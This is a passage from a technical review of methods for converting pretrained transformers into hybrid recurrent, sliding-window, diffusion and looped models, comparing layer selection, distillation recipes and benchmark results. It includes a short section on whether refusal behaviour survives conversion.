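HALO, the conversion procedure of Chen and colleagues, avoids most of this cost. After layer alignment, each attention layer already has a trained recurrent replacement. They swap in one replacement at a time and test the model without further training. The layer's score is

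$$s_i=\frac{R_{\max}-R_i}{C_{\max}-C_i+10^{-6}}$$

where *R*ᵢ and *C*ᵢ are the recall and common-sense scores after replacing layer *i*, and the maxima are the best scores from any single replacement. The formula favours layers that matter for recall but not for common sense. It has a quirk, because the layer with the best common-sense score has a denominator of only one millionth. That layer goes to the top of the list after almost any loss of recall. Even so, a hybrid made from Qwen3-1.7B found 94% of needles at 32,000 tokens, against 68% with even spacing, and 80% against 62% at 128,000.

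Bick and colleagues choose individual attention heads to keep, rather than whole layers. They zero out each head of the original model in turn and measure how much accuracy drops on a synthetic key-value lookup task. They keep the heads whose removal lowers accuracy most and replace the rest with recurrent heads, so one layer can contain both kinds. A converted Llama-3.2-1B with no attention heads kept 49% of the original's average score on retrieval-heavy tests. Keeping ten of the 512 heads raised this to 95%, though the model's MMLU score was still 42.1%, compared with 46.0% for the original.

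Keeping ten heads makes the model no more accurate than keeping a well-placed set of four whole layers, which contain 128 heads, but it uses less memory. Although the ten heads are only about 2% of the original's heads, the cache shrinks to about 8% of its original size, because groups of four heads in the original share their keys and values. For a text of 4,096 tokens, Bick and colleagues give a total of 11 megabytes, compared with 36 for four whole layers and 134 for the original.

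That total is too favourable because it assumes a recurrent state an eighth of the usual size, whereas the 95% score comes from a model with the full-sized state. In a separate test with 20 heads, shrinking the state lowered the retained score from 96% to 90%. With the full-sized state, the paper's formula gives about 15 megabytes for the ten-head model, still less than half the memory of the four-layer hybrid. The largest model in the paper had 1.5 billion parameters, and larger models may spread retrieval over more heads.

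All these rankings test layers or heads one at a time. Lan and colleagues argue that this misses how layers work together, since two layers may do the same job or depend on each other. Their method, FlashMorph, gives every layer both its original attention and a trained recurrent replacement, and mixes the two outputs:

$$h_i=\alpha_i\,h_i^{\text{attention}}+(1-\alpha_i)\,h_i^{\text{recurrent}}$$

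They freeze all the weights and train only the gates *α*, one per layer, all at once. The training texts contain hidden passkeys that the model must repeat at the end. The loss is the distance from the original model's internal vectors plus a penalty of 0.1 times the sum of the gates. The penalty pushes every gate towards zero, so a gate stays high only where attention is hard to replace. The layers with the highest gates keep their attention. Selection takes 20 million tokens and about two GPU hours for Qwen3-1.7B, compared with 15 for HALO's method and over 1,000 for the KL-guided one.

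Lan and colleagues compared these methods on three kinds of recurrent layer, using the same training procedure. Lightning Attention uses fixed decay rates, while gated linear attention and Gated DeltaNet compute theirs from the text. Each hybrid keeps a quarter of Qwen3-1.7B's attention layers, and its score is the average over three tests of extracting facts from documents.

| Selection method | Lightning Attention | Gated linear attention | Gated DeltaNet |
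|---|---|---|---|
| Even spacing | 58.1% | 60.7% | 62.1% |
| KL-guided | 54.5% | 58.7% | 69.6% |
| HALO | 68.1% | 53.1% | 67.9% |
| FlashMorph | 68.1% | 67.7% | 70.2% |

Only FlashMorph beat even spacing in all three columns. The KL-guided method worked well with Gated DeltaNet, as it had for Li and colleagues, but did worse than even spacing with the other two. The best layers to keep therefore can't be determined from the original model alone, or at least these methods don't find them reliably.

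Small differences in this table mean little. The original model scored 67.9%, lower than several of its conversions, so the tests must measure something besides preserved recall. FlashMorph also has an advantage on needle tests because its passkey training closely resembles them. But replacing the passkeys with ordinary text lowered RULER scores by only two to three points on the smaller 0.6-billion-parameter model. On the same model, HALO beat FlashMorph in some needle tests at 128,000 tokens and beyond.

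### HALO and HypeNet

Chen and colleagues also changed the architecture of the hybrid, which they call HypeNet, mainly in how it represents position. Most current transformers use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position, so the match between two tokens depends partly on the distance between them. In a text longer than any in training, some distances are larger than any the model was trained on, and retrieval often fails.

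Existing hybrids usually use RoPE in the attention layers but not in the recurrent ones, which can track order through their decay. HypeNet instead uses RoPE in the recurrent layers, which handle nearby context, and removes it from the attention layers, which compare tokens by content at any distance.

HypeNet's recurrent layers are short-range. They use Lightning Attention, in which each head multiplies its state by a fixed number at every token. In the 32-head models, this number ranges from 0.43 to 0.996, so even the slowest-decaying head loses half of its old content about every 177 tokens. A fact from 10,000 tokens ago can therefore reach the output only through the attention layers.

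Without RoPE, attention still has trouble with long texts, because the softmax spreads its weight over more and more tokens. To sharpen it again, Chen and colleagues multiply the attention scores at position *t* by

$$s_t=\log_a(t+a)$$

With *a* = 500, the factor is 1 at the start and about 1.9 after 131,000 tokens. They choose *a* after training, by testing which value lets the model predict text best. They also normalize the queries and keys in the recurrent layers and add output gates to every layer. The gates and the separate key and value heads for recurrent layers make HypeNet about 10% larger than the original model.

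Removing parts of the position scheme from the 2-billion-parameter HypeNet had a large effect on its needle scores:

| Where the model uses RoPE | 4,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent layers only (HypeNet) | 95.9% | 94.1% | 79.9% |
| All layers | 95.3% | 67.1% | 19.7% |
| No layers | 82.3% | 76.1% | 47.9% |

HALO trains on 2.3 billion tokens, less than 0.01% of Qwen3's pre-training data. Converting the 1.7-billion-parameter model took 91 hours on a single A800 GPU. With a context of 512,000 tokens, the hybrid generates text up to three times as fast as the original model, which runs out of memory at a million tokens.

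Chen and colleagues claim that HypeNet also retrieves better from very long texts than its teacher, Qwen3-1.7B. On one needle test at 256,000 tokens, HypeNet scored 86% and the teacher scored 19%. But Qwen3's standard limit is 40,960 tokens, so testers must stretch its RoPE with a method called YaRN to go further. The teacher's scores then depend heavily on the set-up. On the easiest needle test at 128,000 tokens, Chen and colleagues measured 96% for the stretched teacher, while Lan and colleagues measured 4%.

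HypeNet does worse than its teacher at context lengths closer to the teacher's normal range. On the hardest of the three needle-in-a-haystack tests, it scored 87% at 32,000 tokens and 73% at 64,000, while the teacher scored 100% and 98%. Other groups have since tested HypeNet, including on tasks other than needle retrieval.

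## What converted models lose and how it is recovered

How much a converted model seems to have lost can depend on how it is scored. In *When Perplexity Lies*, Kostelec, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared a 7-billion-parameter RADLADS model with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the transformer it was converted from. On four multiple-choice tests, the RADLADS model was an average of 0.2 percentage points behind in the published scores, which are based on likelihood, but 20.8 points behind when both models had to write their answers.

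### Ranking an answer and writing one

In likelihood scoring, the model doesn't write anything. The tester appends each candidate answer *a* to the question *q* and adds up the log-probabilities that the model gives to the answer's tokens:

$$\text{score}(a)=\sum_j \log p(a_j\mid q,\,a_{<j})$$

The highest-scoring candidate counts as the model's choice, so the model only has to rank the right answer above the wrong ones, even if it would have generated something else. The tester also supplies every token, so an error at one position never becomes part of the model's input at the next.

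In generation scoring, the model writes its own answer, and a program extracts the result or runs the code. Every token the model writes becomes part of its input.

| Test | Original, likelihood | Converted, likelihood | Original, written | Converted, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (science questions) | 81.5% | 81.4% | 91.9% | 75.2% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder ones) | 55.0% | 56.3% | 87.7% | 62.4% |
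| HellaSwag (plausible endings) | 80.5% | 79.0% | 82.3% | 49.9% |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 71.4% | 71.1% | 66.2% | 57.5% |

The two procedures probably differ in more than the scoring. The original's ARC-Challenge score rises by more than 30 points when it writes its answers, so the questions must have been presented in a different form. Some of the converted model's deficit may also come from trouble with the expected answer format. But the converted model did even worse on tasks that have no options to rank, solving 17.4% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, compared with 90.2% for the original, and 31.7% of the programming tasks in HumanEval, compared with 85.4%.

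Developers also use likelihood scores to choose between conversion recipes. Kostelec and colleagues varied six aspects of a conversion of Qwen3-0.6B and found that these scores sometimes ranked the options in the wrong order. Their own recipe, GenDistill, keeps seven of the model's 28 attention layers and replaces the others with Kimi Delta Attention, a variant of Gated DeltaNet with a separate decay rate for each entry of the key. The conversion takes about 800 million tokens. The choices that mattered most for written answers were the training data, computing the loss only on the answer, and freezing the kept attention layers in the last phase. The best version retained 86% to 90% of the original model's accuracy on knowledge tests with written answers.

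### Where earlier conversions fail

People convert models to handle long documents and long answers, and Raje and colleagues tested published conversions on both. For retrieval, they hid facts in texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens and asked the models for one fact, one among several similar facts, or several facts at once. For mathematics, they used six problem sets, ranging from school level to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard competition for high-school students.

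The table gives each converted model's average as a share of the average of the model it was converted from. Llamba is a family of recurrent conversions, and Zebra-Llama is a hybrid that combines Mamba layers with a memory-saving form of attention. Raje and colleagues made the models in the last two rows with their own method, on-policy attention linearization (OPAL).

| Converted model | Type | Common sense and MMLU | Retrieval | Mathematics |
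|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADLADS, 7B | Recurrent | 97% | 0.1% | 22% |
| Llamba, 3B | Recurrent | 100% | 1% | 47% |
| Zebra-Llama, 8B | Hybrid | 97% | 68% | 60% |
| HypeNet, 5B | Hybrid | 94% | 58% | 11% |
| OPAL, from Qwen3-4B | Hybrid | 87% | 100% | 83% |
| OPAL, from MiMo-7B-RL | Hybrid | 94% | 101% | 93% |

A converted model can score well on simple retrieval and still do poorly on harder retrieval and math. The 5-billion-parameter HypeNet found a single hidden fact 96% of the time at 32,000 tokens, but only 28% of the time when the text also contained similar facts with different names. It solved 14.9% of the math problems in GSM8K, compared with 92.3% for the original model, Qwen3-4B.

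### Errors that feed on themselves

Raje and colleagues blame the collapse on compounding errors. If a converted model writes one wrong token in the middle of a solution, the next token depends on it, and so does the recurrent state, which now summarizes text the original model would not have written. The model then computes each later token from that state. Some of the sample outputs in their paper degenerate into repetition or unrelated prose.

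A rough calculation shows why short tests miss this. If each token has a probability ε of sending the answer off course, and the model never recovers, an answer of *n* tokens stays on course with probability

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

If the probability of an error at each token is ε = 0.001, a ten-token answer has a 99% chance of containing no errors, and a 2,000-token answer has a 14% chance. One of the AIME solutions in the paper has almost 10,000 tokens of reasoning, which gives it a chance of less than one in 20,000. These figures are rough, because real errors aren't independent and models sometimes correct themselves. Ordinary transformers make such errors too, but their attention layers can still look up the exact wording of the problem.

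The distillation in earlier recipes is off-policy, meaning the student learns to predict the next token in text it didn't write. This doesn't prepare it for its own mistakes, even when the teacher wrote the text, because the student is never trained on what follows one of its own errors.

### Training on the student's own text

OPAL begins much like the other recipes. Raje and colleagues match the new layers to the old ones on 100 million tokens, then distill on 600 million tokens in texts of 4,000 tokens and another 300 million in texts of 32,000. On-policy distillation uses the remaining 2 billion tokens. The student receives a prompt *x* and writes a continuation *y* of *H* tokens. The frozen teacher then reads the continuation and gives its own probabilities at every position. The loss is the reverse KL divergence:

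$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\sum_w p_\theta(w\mid x,y_{<t})\,\log\frac{p_\theta(w\mid x,y_{<t})}{p_T(w\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

This is the forward KL loss with the student's and teacher's distributions swapped. The student's probabilities now weight the sum, so the loss is large when the student is likely to generate text that has low probability under the teacher.

For example, suppose the teacher gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.499 and 0.001, and the third token is a mistake. One student gives them 0.98, 0.019 and 0.001, so it almost always picks the first. Another gives them 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, so it covers both good tokens but makes the mistake a fifth of the time.

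| Student | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Almost always picks one good token | 1.29 | 0.60 |
| Covers both, often makes the mistake | 0.22 | 0.88 |

Forward KL favours a student that makes a mistake at every fifth token over one that neglects a good alternative, and reverse KL does the opposite. When a model has to write thousands of tokens in a row, neglecting a good alternative usually does less harm.

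Long outputs take a lot of compute to generate, and early in training they soon turn into nonsense. Raje and colleagues therefore start with outputs of 512 tokens. Whenever the divergence has improved by less than 2% for 30 training steps, they double the length, up to 32,000 tokens. They add retrieval tasks once the outputs reach 1,000 tokens and switch to harder mathematics later. The teacher is the original model rather than a stronger one, because the aim is to restore lost abilities.

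They also train the attention layers they keep, whereas Kostelec and colleagues got better results by freezing theirs. The two recipes differ in model size, data and loss, so each choice may be right for its own recipe.

### What 3 billion tokens restored

Raje and colleagues converted Qwen3-4B and MiMo-7B-RL, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Xiaomi. Both students averaged about 100% of their original's retrieval score, but the MiMo student's results were uneven. Its accuracy at 32,000 tokens fell from the original's 92.8% to 83.8% when the text contained similar facts, but it scored 100% at retrieving several facts at once, against the original's 76.2%. The training also included synthetic retrieval tasks at the same lengths as the test, so the result shows that these hybrids can learn to retrieve but is weaker evidence about unfamiliar kinds of retrieval.

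Mathematics scores recovered best on the easier tests. The paper reports some AIME results twice, with different numbers. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in a single attempt, first from the paper's main mathematics table and then from its table comparing OPAL with conversions without distillation.

| Model and test | Original | OPAL, main mathematics table | OPAL, comparison table |
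|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 96.4% | 92.0% | 92.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 73.8% | 52.5% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 63.7% | 40.4% | 35.0% |
| MiMo-7B-RL, MATH-500 | 97.0% | 93.8% | 93.8% |
| MiMo-7B-RL, AIME 2024 | 73.3% | 65.4% | 59.6% |
| MiMo-7B-RL, AIME 2025 | 67.9% | 47.5% | 47.1% |

Both tables describe students trained with the full 2 billion on-policy tokens, and the paper doesn't explain the differences. The losses on AIME are substantial in both, but they look smaller if a problem counts as solved when any of eight attempts succeeds. In the main mathematics table, the MiMo student then solves 83.3% of AIME 2024, the same as its original, and the Qwen student solves 80.0%, compared with 86.7% for its original. So the students can still find most of the solutions, but less reliably.

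MATH-500 scores levelled off early in the on-policy stage, but AIME scores were still rising near the end, so more training might recover more of the lost accuracy. The method also works with more than one type of recurrent layer. In the paper's comparison of architectures, the Qwen hybrid with Mamba-3 layers reached 91.0% on MATH-500 and 50.0% on AIME 2024 with half as many on-policy tokens. Raje and colleagues name one earlier conversion, Priming, that also kept strong long-text reasoning. It kept attention in half the layers and used 150 billion tokens.

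### How much comes from on-policy training

To isolate the effect of on-policy training, Raje and colleagues took the Qwen hybrid from before that stage and continued training it in three ways. All three used prompts from the same mixture, but the text came from the student in one, the data set in another and the teacher in the third. These scores are from the paper's table of off-policy controls.

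| Source of the text | MATH-500, 200M tokens | MATH-500, 400M | AIME 2024, 200M | AIME 2024, 400M | AIME 2025, 200M | AIME 2025, 400M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 83.6% | 87.0% | 23.3% | 33.3% | 18.8% | 31.7% |
| Data set | 77.3% | 78.1% | 12.5% | 17.1% | 14.6% | 15.8% |
| Teacher | 75.5% | 80.0% | 12.9% | 17.5% | 13.8% | 16.7% |

At 400 million tokens, on-policy training almost doubled the AIME scores. Its advantage over off-policy training also grew from the smaller token budget to the larger, as one would expect if off-policy training leaves a class of errors uncorrected.

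The on-policy runs use the same number of tokens but more compute, because the student has to generate its training text one token at a time, while the off-policy runs use an existing data set. The off-policy runs also appear to use forward KL. If so, the runs differ in loss as well as text, and some of the gain could come from the loss.

Off-policy training also helped, bringing the hybrid to about 80% on MATH-500. HypeNet, converted from the same original model, scored 11.8%. The comparison is loose because HypeNet has a different design and was not trained in long reasoning, but it suggests that suitable data accounts for much of the recovery on moderately hard problems. On-policy training matters most for the hardest problems, which need the longest answers.

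These gains came with lower scores on common-sense tests and MMLU. The Qwen student's average across them fell from 68.6% to 59.6%, and its MMLU score alone fell from 70.1% to 57.2%. HypeNet kept an average of 64.8%. The MiMo student lost less than the Qwen student, with its average falling from 61.9% to 58.0%. Raje and colleagues accept this loss in exchange for preserving long-text abilities. A likely cause is the narrow set of prompts, which were mostly mathematics and retrieval with some general instructions. If so, a broader mixture might avoid part of the loss, but they didn't test one.

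### The dispute over the sliding window

Sliding-window attention is a much simpler way to give a transformer a fixed-size memory. Each token attends only to the most recent tokens, and the model discards older keys and values. This breaks most transformers unless they also keep the keys and values of the first few tokens. Softmax weights must add up to one, so a head still has to put its weight somewhere when no token is relevant, and many heads learn to put it on these first tokens, known as attention sinks.

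*Sliding-window beats linear attention* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, Cameron and colleagues, 2026) applied a 64-token window, including four sinks, to 11 models with up to 72 billion parameters, without any training. On MMLU and five common-sense tests, the windowed models kept 99.0% of the originals' average score. The best earlier conversions, from RADLADS, kept 99.1% after distillation. One row of the results looks wrong, because the windowed version of the reasoning model QwQ-32B has exactly the same score as the original on all six tests. Without that row, the windowed models still score close to the originals.

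These are all likelihood scores on short questions. A model with a 64-token window can still attend directly to most of such a question, and its stacked layers can pass along information from further back. If a model can score 99% after losing nearly all its long-range attention, a 99% score for a converted model is no evidence that its recurrent layers retain any information.

When models have to write, the same window fails. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

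| Version | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.6% | 64.0% |
| Window of 64 tokens | 0.0% | 12.8% |
| Window of 256 tokens | 25.4% | 40.2% |
| Window of 512 tokens | 41.7% | 39.6% |
| RADLADS with RWKV-6 layers | 2.8% | 40.9% |
| RADLADS with RWKV-7 layers | 29.6% | 45.1% |

For each of the five models in this test, a 512-token window had the best average score of the fixed-memory versions, though it used more memory than a recurrent layer when measured on a small transformer. Its average was still far below the original model's. On a part of RULER that tests retrieval from long texts, it scored 22.7%, compared with 98.6% for the original and 5.0% and 10.9% for the two RADLADS models.

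Exact scores on such tests depend heavily on the set-up. The RADLADS model with RWKV-6 layers scored 2.8% on GSM8K here, 17.4% in the test by Kostelec and colleagues and 27.4% in that by Raje and colleagues. It is therefore safer to compare scores within one study than between studies.

Raje and colleagues then compared OPAL with the untrained window. They kept the same nine full attention layers and gave the other 27 a 256-token window with four sinks. The Qwen version fell to 17.4% on MATH-500 and solved no AIME problems, while the MiMo version fell to 51.0% on MATH-500 and 1.7% on AIME. When a 32,000-token text contained only one hidden fact, neither version ever found it, even though nine layers could attend to the whole text.

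Both findings can be right because the comparisons differed. Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues compared the window with off-policy conversions that had little training, and left out hybrids with full attention layers. Raje and colleagues compared it with a hybrid trained on 3 billion tokens, including 2 billion from text it had generated. Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues recommend the window when training is limited, and grant that recurrent layers may come close after extensive training.

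OPAL has not been compared with a windowed hybrid given the same on-policy training. Its result therefore shows that training beats no training, but not that Gated DeltaNet is a better replacement for attention than a window. Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues expect further training to improve the windowed model, and call for a comparison at several token budgets.

### A definition of lossless

Windows and recurrent layers can also work together. Hauzenberger, Schmidinger and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures*, replaced every attention layer with a combination of the two. The recurrent part is an mLSTM, a form of linear attention with gates for writing and forgetting, from the xLSTM family. A learned gate *o* between 0 and 1 mixes the outputs separately for each head and token:

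$$h_t=o_t\,h_t^{\text{mLSTM}}+(1-o_t)\,h_t^{\text{window}}$$

In tests, adding the window to the mLSTM lowered the loss considerably, and adding four sink tokens lowered it further. The mLSTM alone reproduced the sinks poorly, probably because its state gradually loses information about the start of the text.

They also proposed a definition of lossless distillation. Let $A_S(b)$ and $A_T(b)$ be the student's and teacher's scores on benchmark *b*. The student passes that benchmark at tolerance α if

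$$A_S(b)\ge(1-\alpha)\,A_T(b)$$

Distillation is lossless if the student passes at least half of the benchmarks with a tolerance α of 0. For other students, the measure is α\*, the smallest tolerance at which they pass at least half.

On tests that require written answers, the student of Llama-3.1-8B reached α\* = 0, so it was lossless by this definition. The student of Olmo3-7B reached 0.01. For the instruction-following versions, α\* was 0.02 for Llama and 0.05 for Qwen2.5-7B. The two earlier conversions in the base-model comparison, one from RADLADS, had α\* = 1, the worst possible value.

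But the definition puts no limit on losses in the other half of the benchmarks, so a conversion can count as lossless even if the student gets much worse at something a user needs. The Olmo student, with a tolerance of only 0.01, fell from 50.6% to 36.8% on the short programming tasks in MBPP. The instruction-following Qwen student fell from 36% to 22% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 74% to 65% on MATH-500.

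Retrieval suffered most. When a single needle was hidden in 16,000 tokens of text, the Llama student found it 2.4% of the time, while the original model always found it. Hauzenberger and colleagues trained on texts of 4,096 tokens, and an unconverted transformer given similar training also showed a large loss on long texts. The loss could therefore come partly from the training data and not only from the fixed-size memory.

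The conversion also improved some abilities. For the instruction-following students, Hauzenberger and colleagues trained four specialists, in mathematics, science, code and chat, on about 5 billion tokens each and averaged their weights. The merged Llama student scored 55% on the MATH test, compared with 50% for the original model and 37% for a single student trained on all four fields with the same 20 billion tokens. GPT-5.1 also rated both merged students above their originals in MT-Bench conversations. Some of the students' scores therefore come from new learning, and these gains can hide losses when scores are averaged.

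### Do refusals survive?

Chat models learn to refuse some harmful requests, usually late in training. Conversion could weaken this behaviour without affecting any score mentioned so far. No published study appears to have tested this directly, by sending the same harmful requests to a model before and after conversion. Raje and colleagues measured retrieval, mathematics and general knowledge, and Hauzenberger and colleagues also measured code and instruction-following, but neither group measured refusals.

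Indirect evidence is mixed on whether refusal survives conversion. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) found closely related internal signals for refusal in transformers, recurrent models and a hybrid, so recurrent layers do not prevent refusal in principle, but none of these models had been converted from another architecture. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) traces refusal mainly to the feed-forward layers, which conversion copies. But in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026), attention recognizes a harmful request and the feed-forward layers then produce the refusal. In that case, a new recurrent layer could fail to pass on the signal even though the feed-forward layers are intact.

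The further training is a separate risk. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) reports that ordinary distillation for reasoning systematically weakened safety behaviour, even without a change of architecture. On-policy distillation can, however, teach a student to refuse. In an example from *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026), a small student had answered a request for tools that collect email addresses, but learned to refuse it during on-policy distillation, also without a change of architecture. The data sets that Raje and colleagues list for OPAL's on-policy stage cover mathematics, general instructions and retrieval. None is a collection of harmful requests, so the teacher would have had few chances to correct a student that had stopped refusing.

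## Conversions that change how the model generates, repeats or reads

A model with recurrent layers in place of attention still reads word pieces, passes them once through a fixed stack of layers and predicts the next piece. Of three other conversions, one changes the order in which the model generates text, one changes how many times it runs its layers, and one changes the units it reads.

### From the next token to missing tokens

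A masked diffusion model generates text by filling in a row of placeholders called mask tokens. In each pass, it predicts all the masked tokens at once and keeps only the most probable predictions, repeating until no masks are left. One pass can fill in several tokens, whereas an ordinary autoregressive model needs a pass for each.

Two things have to change in a trained transformer. The first is the training objective. Instead of hiding only the next token, the developer hides a random share *t* of the text and trains the model to restore it. Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues (2026), in *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model*, give the loss as an average over all values of *t* between 0 and 1:

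$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{t}\Bigl[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i\ \text{masked}}\log p_\theta(x_i\mid \tilde{x}_t)\Bigr]$$

Here $\tilde{x}_t$ is the masked text, and *x*ᵢ is the original token at position *i*. The factor 1/*t* makes up for the varying number of masks. In a text of 1,000 tokens, *t* = 0.1 masks about 100 and *t* = 0.5 about 500, but dividing by *t* gives the masked tokens a total weight of about 1,000 in both cases.

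The second change is to the attention mask, the rule that decides which positions each token can draw on. In an ordinary model, token 2 can draw only on tokens 1 and 2. A diffusion model also needs the later tokens. But if every token depends on every other, each new word changes all the keys and values, and the KV cache becomes useless. Most recent models therefore use block diffusion, which writes blocks from left to right and fills in the blanks within each block. For a text of six tokens, the rules are:

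| Position | Left to right | Blocks of three | One block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 2 can draw on | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–6 |
| Token 4 can draw on | 1–4 | 1–6 | 1–6 |

None of this changes the shape of a weight matrix, so all the weights carry over. The outputs don't line up, however, because an ordinary model's output at position 5 predicts token 6, while a diffusion model's predicts token 5. According to *Don't Retrain, Align* (2026), the first systematic conversions dealt with this by shifting the outputs by one position.

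The diffusion models DiffuGPT and DiffuLLaMA were converted from GPT-2 and Meta's LLaMA models with 127 million to 7 billion parameters. The survey *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (2025) reports that the conversions took fewer than 200 billion tokens, which is less than a tenth of what Meta used to train Llama 2. DiffuLLaMA came close to Llama 2 7B but trailed it on some benchmarks.

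*Dream 7B* (2025) built on this work, starting from Qwen2.5, but still scored well below the original model. *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion* (Fu, Whalen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the instruction-following version of Dream averaged 40.5% on ten tests, against 54.6% for Qwen2.5-7B, and scored 43.0% on MATH-500, against 75.1%. The two models had different instruction training and the testers used different software to evaluate them, so the conversion may not explain the whole gap.

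A developer can also train a diffusion model from random weights. Nie, Zhu and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter LLaDA this way in *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025). Its successor, described in *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026), has a higher average score than Dream but was trained on 12 trillion tokens. Kuleshov and colleagues mention estimates that diffusion needs 16 times as much compute as ordinary training to reach the same perplexity, though later work has made diffusion training more efficient.

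### LLaDA2.0 and its successors

The largest diffusion conversions come from the Chinese company Ant Group. They share the LLaDA name, but Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLaDA2.0*, started from Ant's own mixtures of experts, Ling-mini-2.0 with 16 billion parameters and Ling-flash-2.0 with 100 billion. They treated an ordinary model as a block diffusion model with a block size of one, which suggested a gradual route:

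1. Raise the block size from 1 to 4, 32, 64 and finally 4,096 tokens, so that a whole training text is one block.
2. Train on a large amount of text at that size. This is cheaper per token than training with small blocks, which requires the model to process a clean copy of the text alongside the masked one.
3. Lower the block size again in steps, to 32 tokens, so that the finished model can use a KV cache.

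Training could become unstable even with all the weights in place. The mask token was in the Ling models' vocabulary but had never appeared in their training, so its embedding had shrunk to almost zero. Bie and colleagues added random noise to the embedding during the first training steps instead of re-initialising it, which risked damaging the other weights.

| Test | Ling-mini-2.0 | LLaDA2.0-mini | Ling-flash-2.0 | LLaDA2.0-flash |
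|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 47 benchmarks | 65.8 | 64.3 | 72.2 | 73.2 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 56.8 | 48.0 | 67.1 | 62.0 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 47.7 | 36.7 | 55.9 | 60.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 86.0 | 86.6 | 86.0 | 94.5 |

The larger conversion beat its source on average, but its whole lead came from four benchmarks: one on calling software functions, two on programming and one on reasoning in Chinese. It was slightly behind on the other 43 together. The LLaDA2.0 models also went through their own instruction training, then trained on 1.5 million pairs of better and worse answers, so the gains may not come from diffusion. The smaller model's losses on science and competition mathematics resemble those of the recurrent conversions.

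The clear benefit is speed. After extra training to make its correct predictions more confident, LLaDA2.0-flash wrote 535 tokens per second, compared with 237 and 256 for two ordinary models, one of them Ling-flash-2.0. The paper doesn't give the total number of tokens used for conversion, but it was probably more than 100 billion, because the team dropped a masking technique for this stage after finding that it helped only below that number.

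A model that writes several tokens at once can choose words that don't fit together. Kuleshov and colleagues give the example of a model that could write either "she sells" or "they sell" but writes "she sell", because it chose both words in the same pass. A plain masked diffusion model can't correct this kind of error, since its training never includes a wrong word to replace. Bie, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *LLaDA2.1*, added wrong words to the training by replacing some tokens with random ones. The new model can overwrite its own tokens, so it can accept less certain ones at first.

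On a set of 33 benchmarks, the 100-billion-parameter version of LLaDA2.1 averaged 73.5 in its careful mode, where it generated 3.6 tokens per pass, and 72.3 in its fast mode, where it generated 5.9. Its source, Ling-flash-2.0, averaged 71.5. The smaller version still scored slightly below its source, at 63.9 against 64.7. LLaDA2.1 was also trained with reinforcement learning, so it's unclear how much of the improvement comes from editing.

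### What the diffusion training itself adds

Fu and colleagues, at NVIDIA, ran the controlled comparison that the LLaDA papers lack. They converted Ministral 3 models with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters so that each could write in either way. First they trained on a trillion tokens with ordinary next-token prediction, then on 300 billion with both losses together:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{next token}}+0.3\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{diffusion}}$$

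When generating text left to right, the 8-billion-parameter base model averaged 71.9% on 12 tests, 5.1 points more than Ministral 3. Almost none of that lead came from the diffusion loss. When Fu and colleagues trained models with and without it on the same number of tokens, it added 0.14 points to the base model's average and 0.43 to the instruction-following model's. The rest of the lead presumably came from further training on a trillion tokens of NVIDIA's data.

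Their smaller experiments also suggest that changing the generation method lowers scores only slightly by itself. After the first trillion tokens, training on 25 billion tokens with both losses brought diffusion generation to 69.8% on six programming and mathematics tests, against 70.6% for the same model generating left to right. In a separate test, adding the next-token loss raised the diffusion score by 7.5 points.

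A model that can generate text both ways can draft a block by diffusion, compute in one further pass what it would have generated from left to right, and keep the draft up to the first token that differs. On one type of NVIDIA GPU serving a single user, the 8-billion-parameter model generated text up to 3.3 times as fast this way as it did from left to right alone.

Google made a similar trade-off in June 2026. O'Donoghue and Flennerhag, in *DiffusionGemma*, describe a 26-billion-parameter mixture of experts, built on Gemma 4, that generates text up to four times as fast on GPUs. Kuleshov and colleagues list it as a conversion from Gemma's weights. The model starts from random tokens instead of masks, so it can revise any position. The marketing firm Digital Applied (2026) reports that Google's scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, were 77.6 for DiffusionGemma and 82.6 for Gemma 4.

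### From a fixed stack to repeated layers

An ordinary transformer runs each layer once per token. A looped, or depth-recurrent, model runs some of its layers many times, so it can use more computation per token without more weights. The recurrence is over layers rather than along the text, and the model keeps its attention layers. In *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence*, McLeish, Li and colleagues (2025) built such models from three transformers with about a billion parameters each.

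They divided the layers into a prelude *P*, a block *R* that repeats, and a coda *C*. For a text *x* and *r* repetitions, the model computes

$$e=P(x),\qquad s_i=R(e,s_{i-1})\ \text{ for } i=1,\dots,r,\qquad \text{output}=C(s_r)$$

The first state, *s*₀, is random noise. On every repetition, a small new layer combines the current state with the prelude's output *e*, so the original text stays available. The last layer of the block can feed the first because all the layers add to the same vector.

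TinyLlama, one of the three source models, has 22 layers. McLeish and colleagues used the first four as the prelude, layers 11 to 18 as the repeating block and the last four as the coda. They discarded the other six, keeping 73% of the non-embedding weights. Choosing layers this way worked better than using a standard method for finding unimportant layers.

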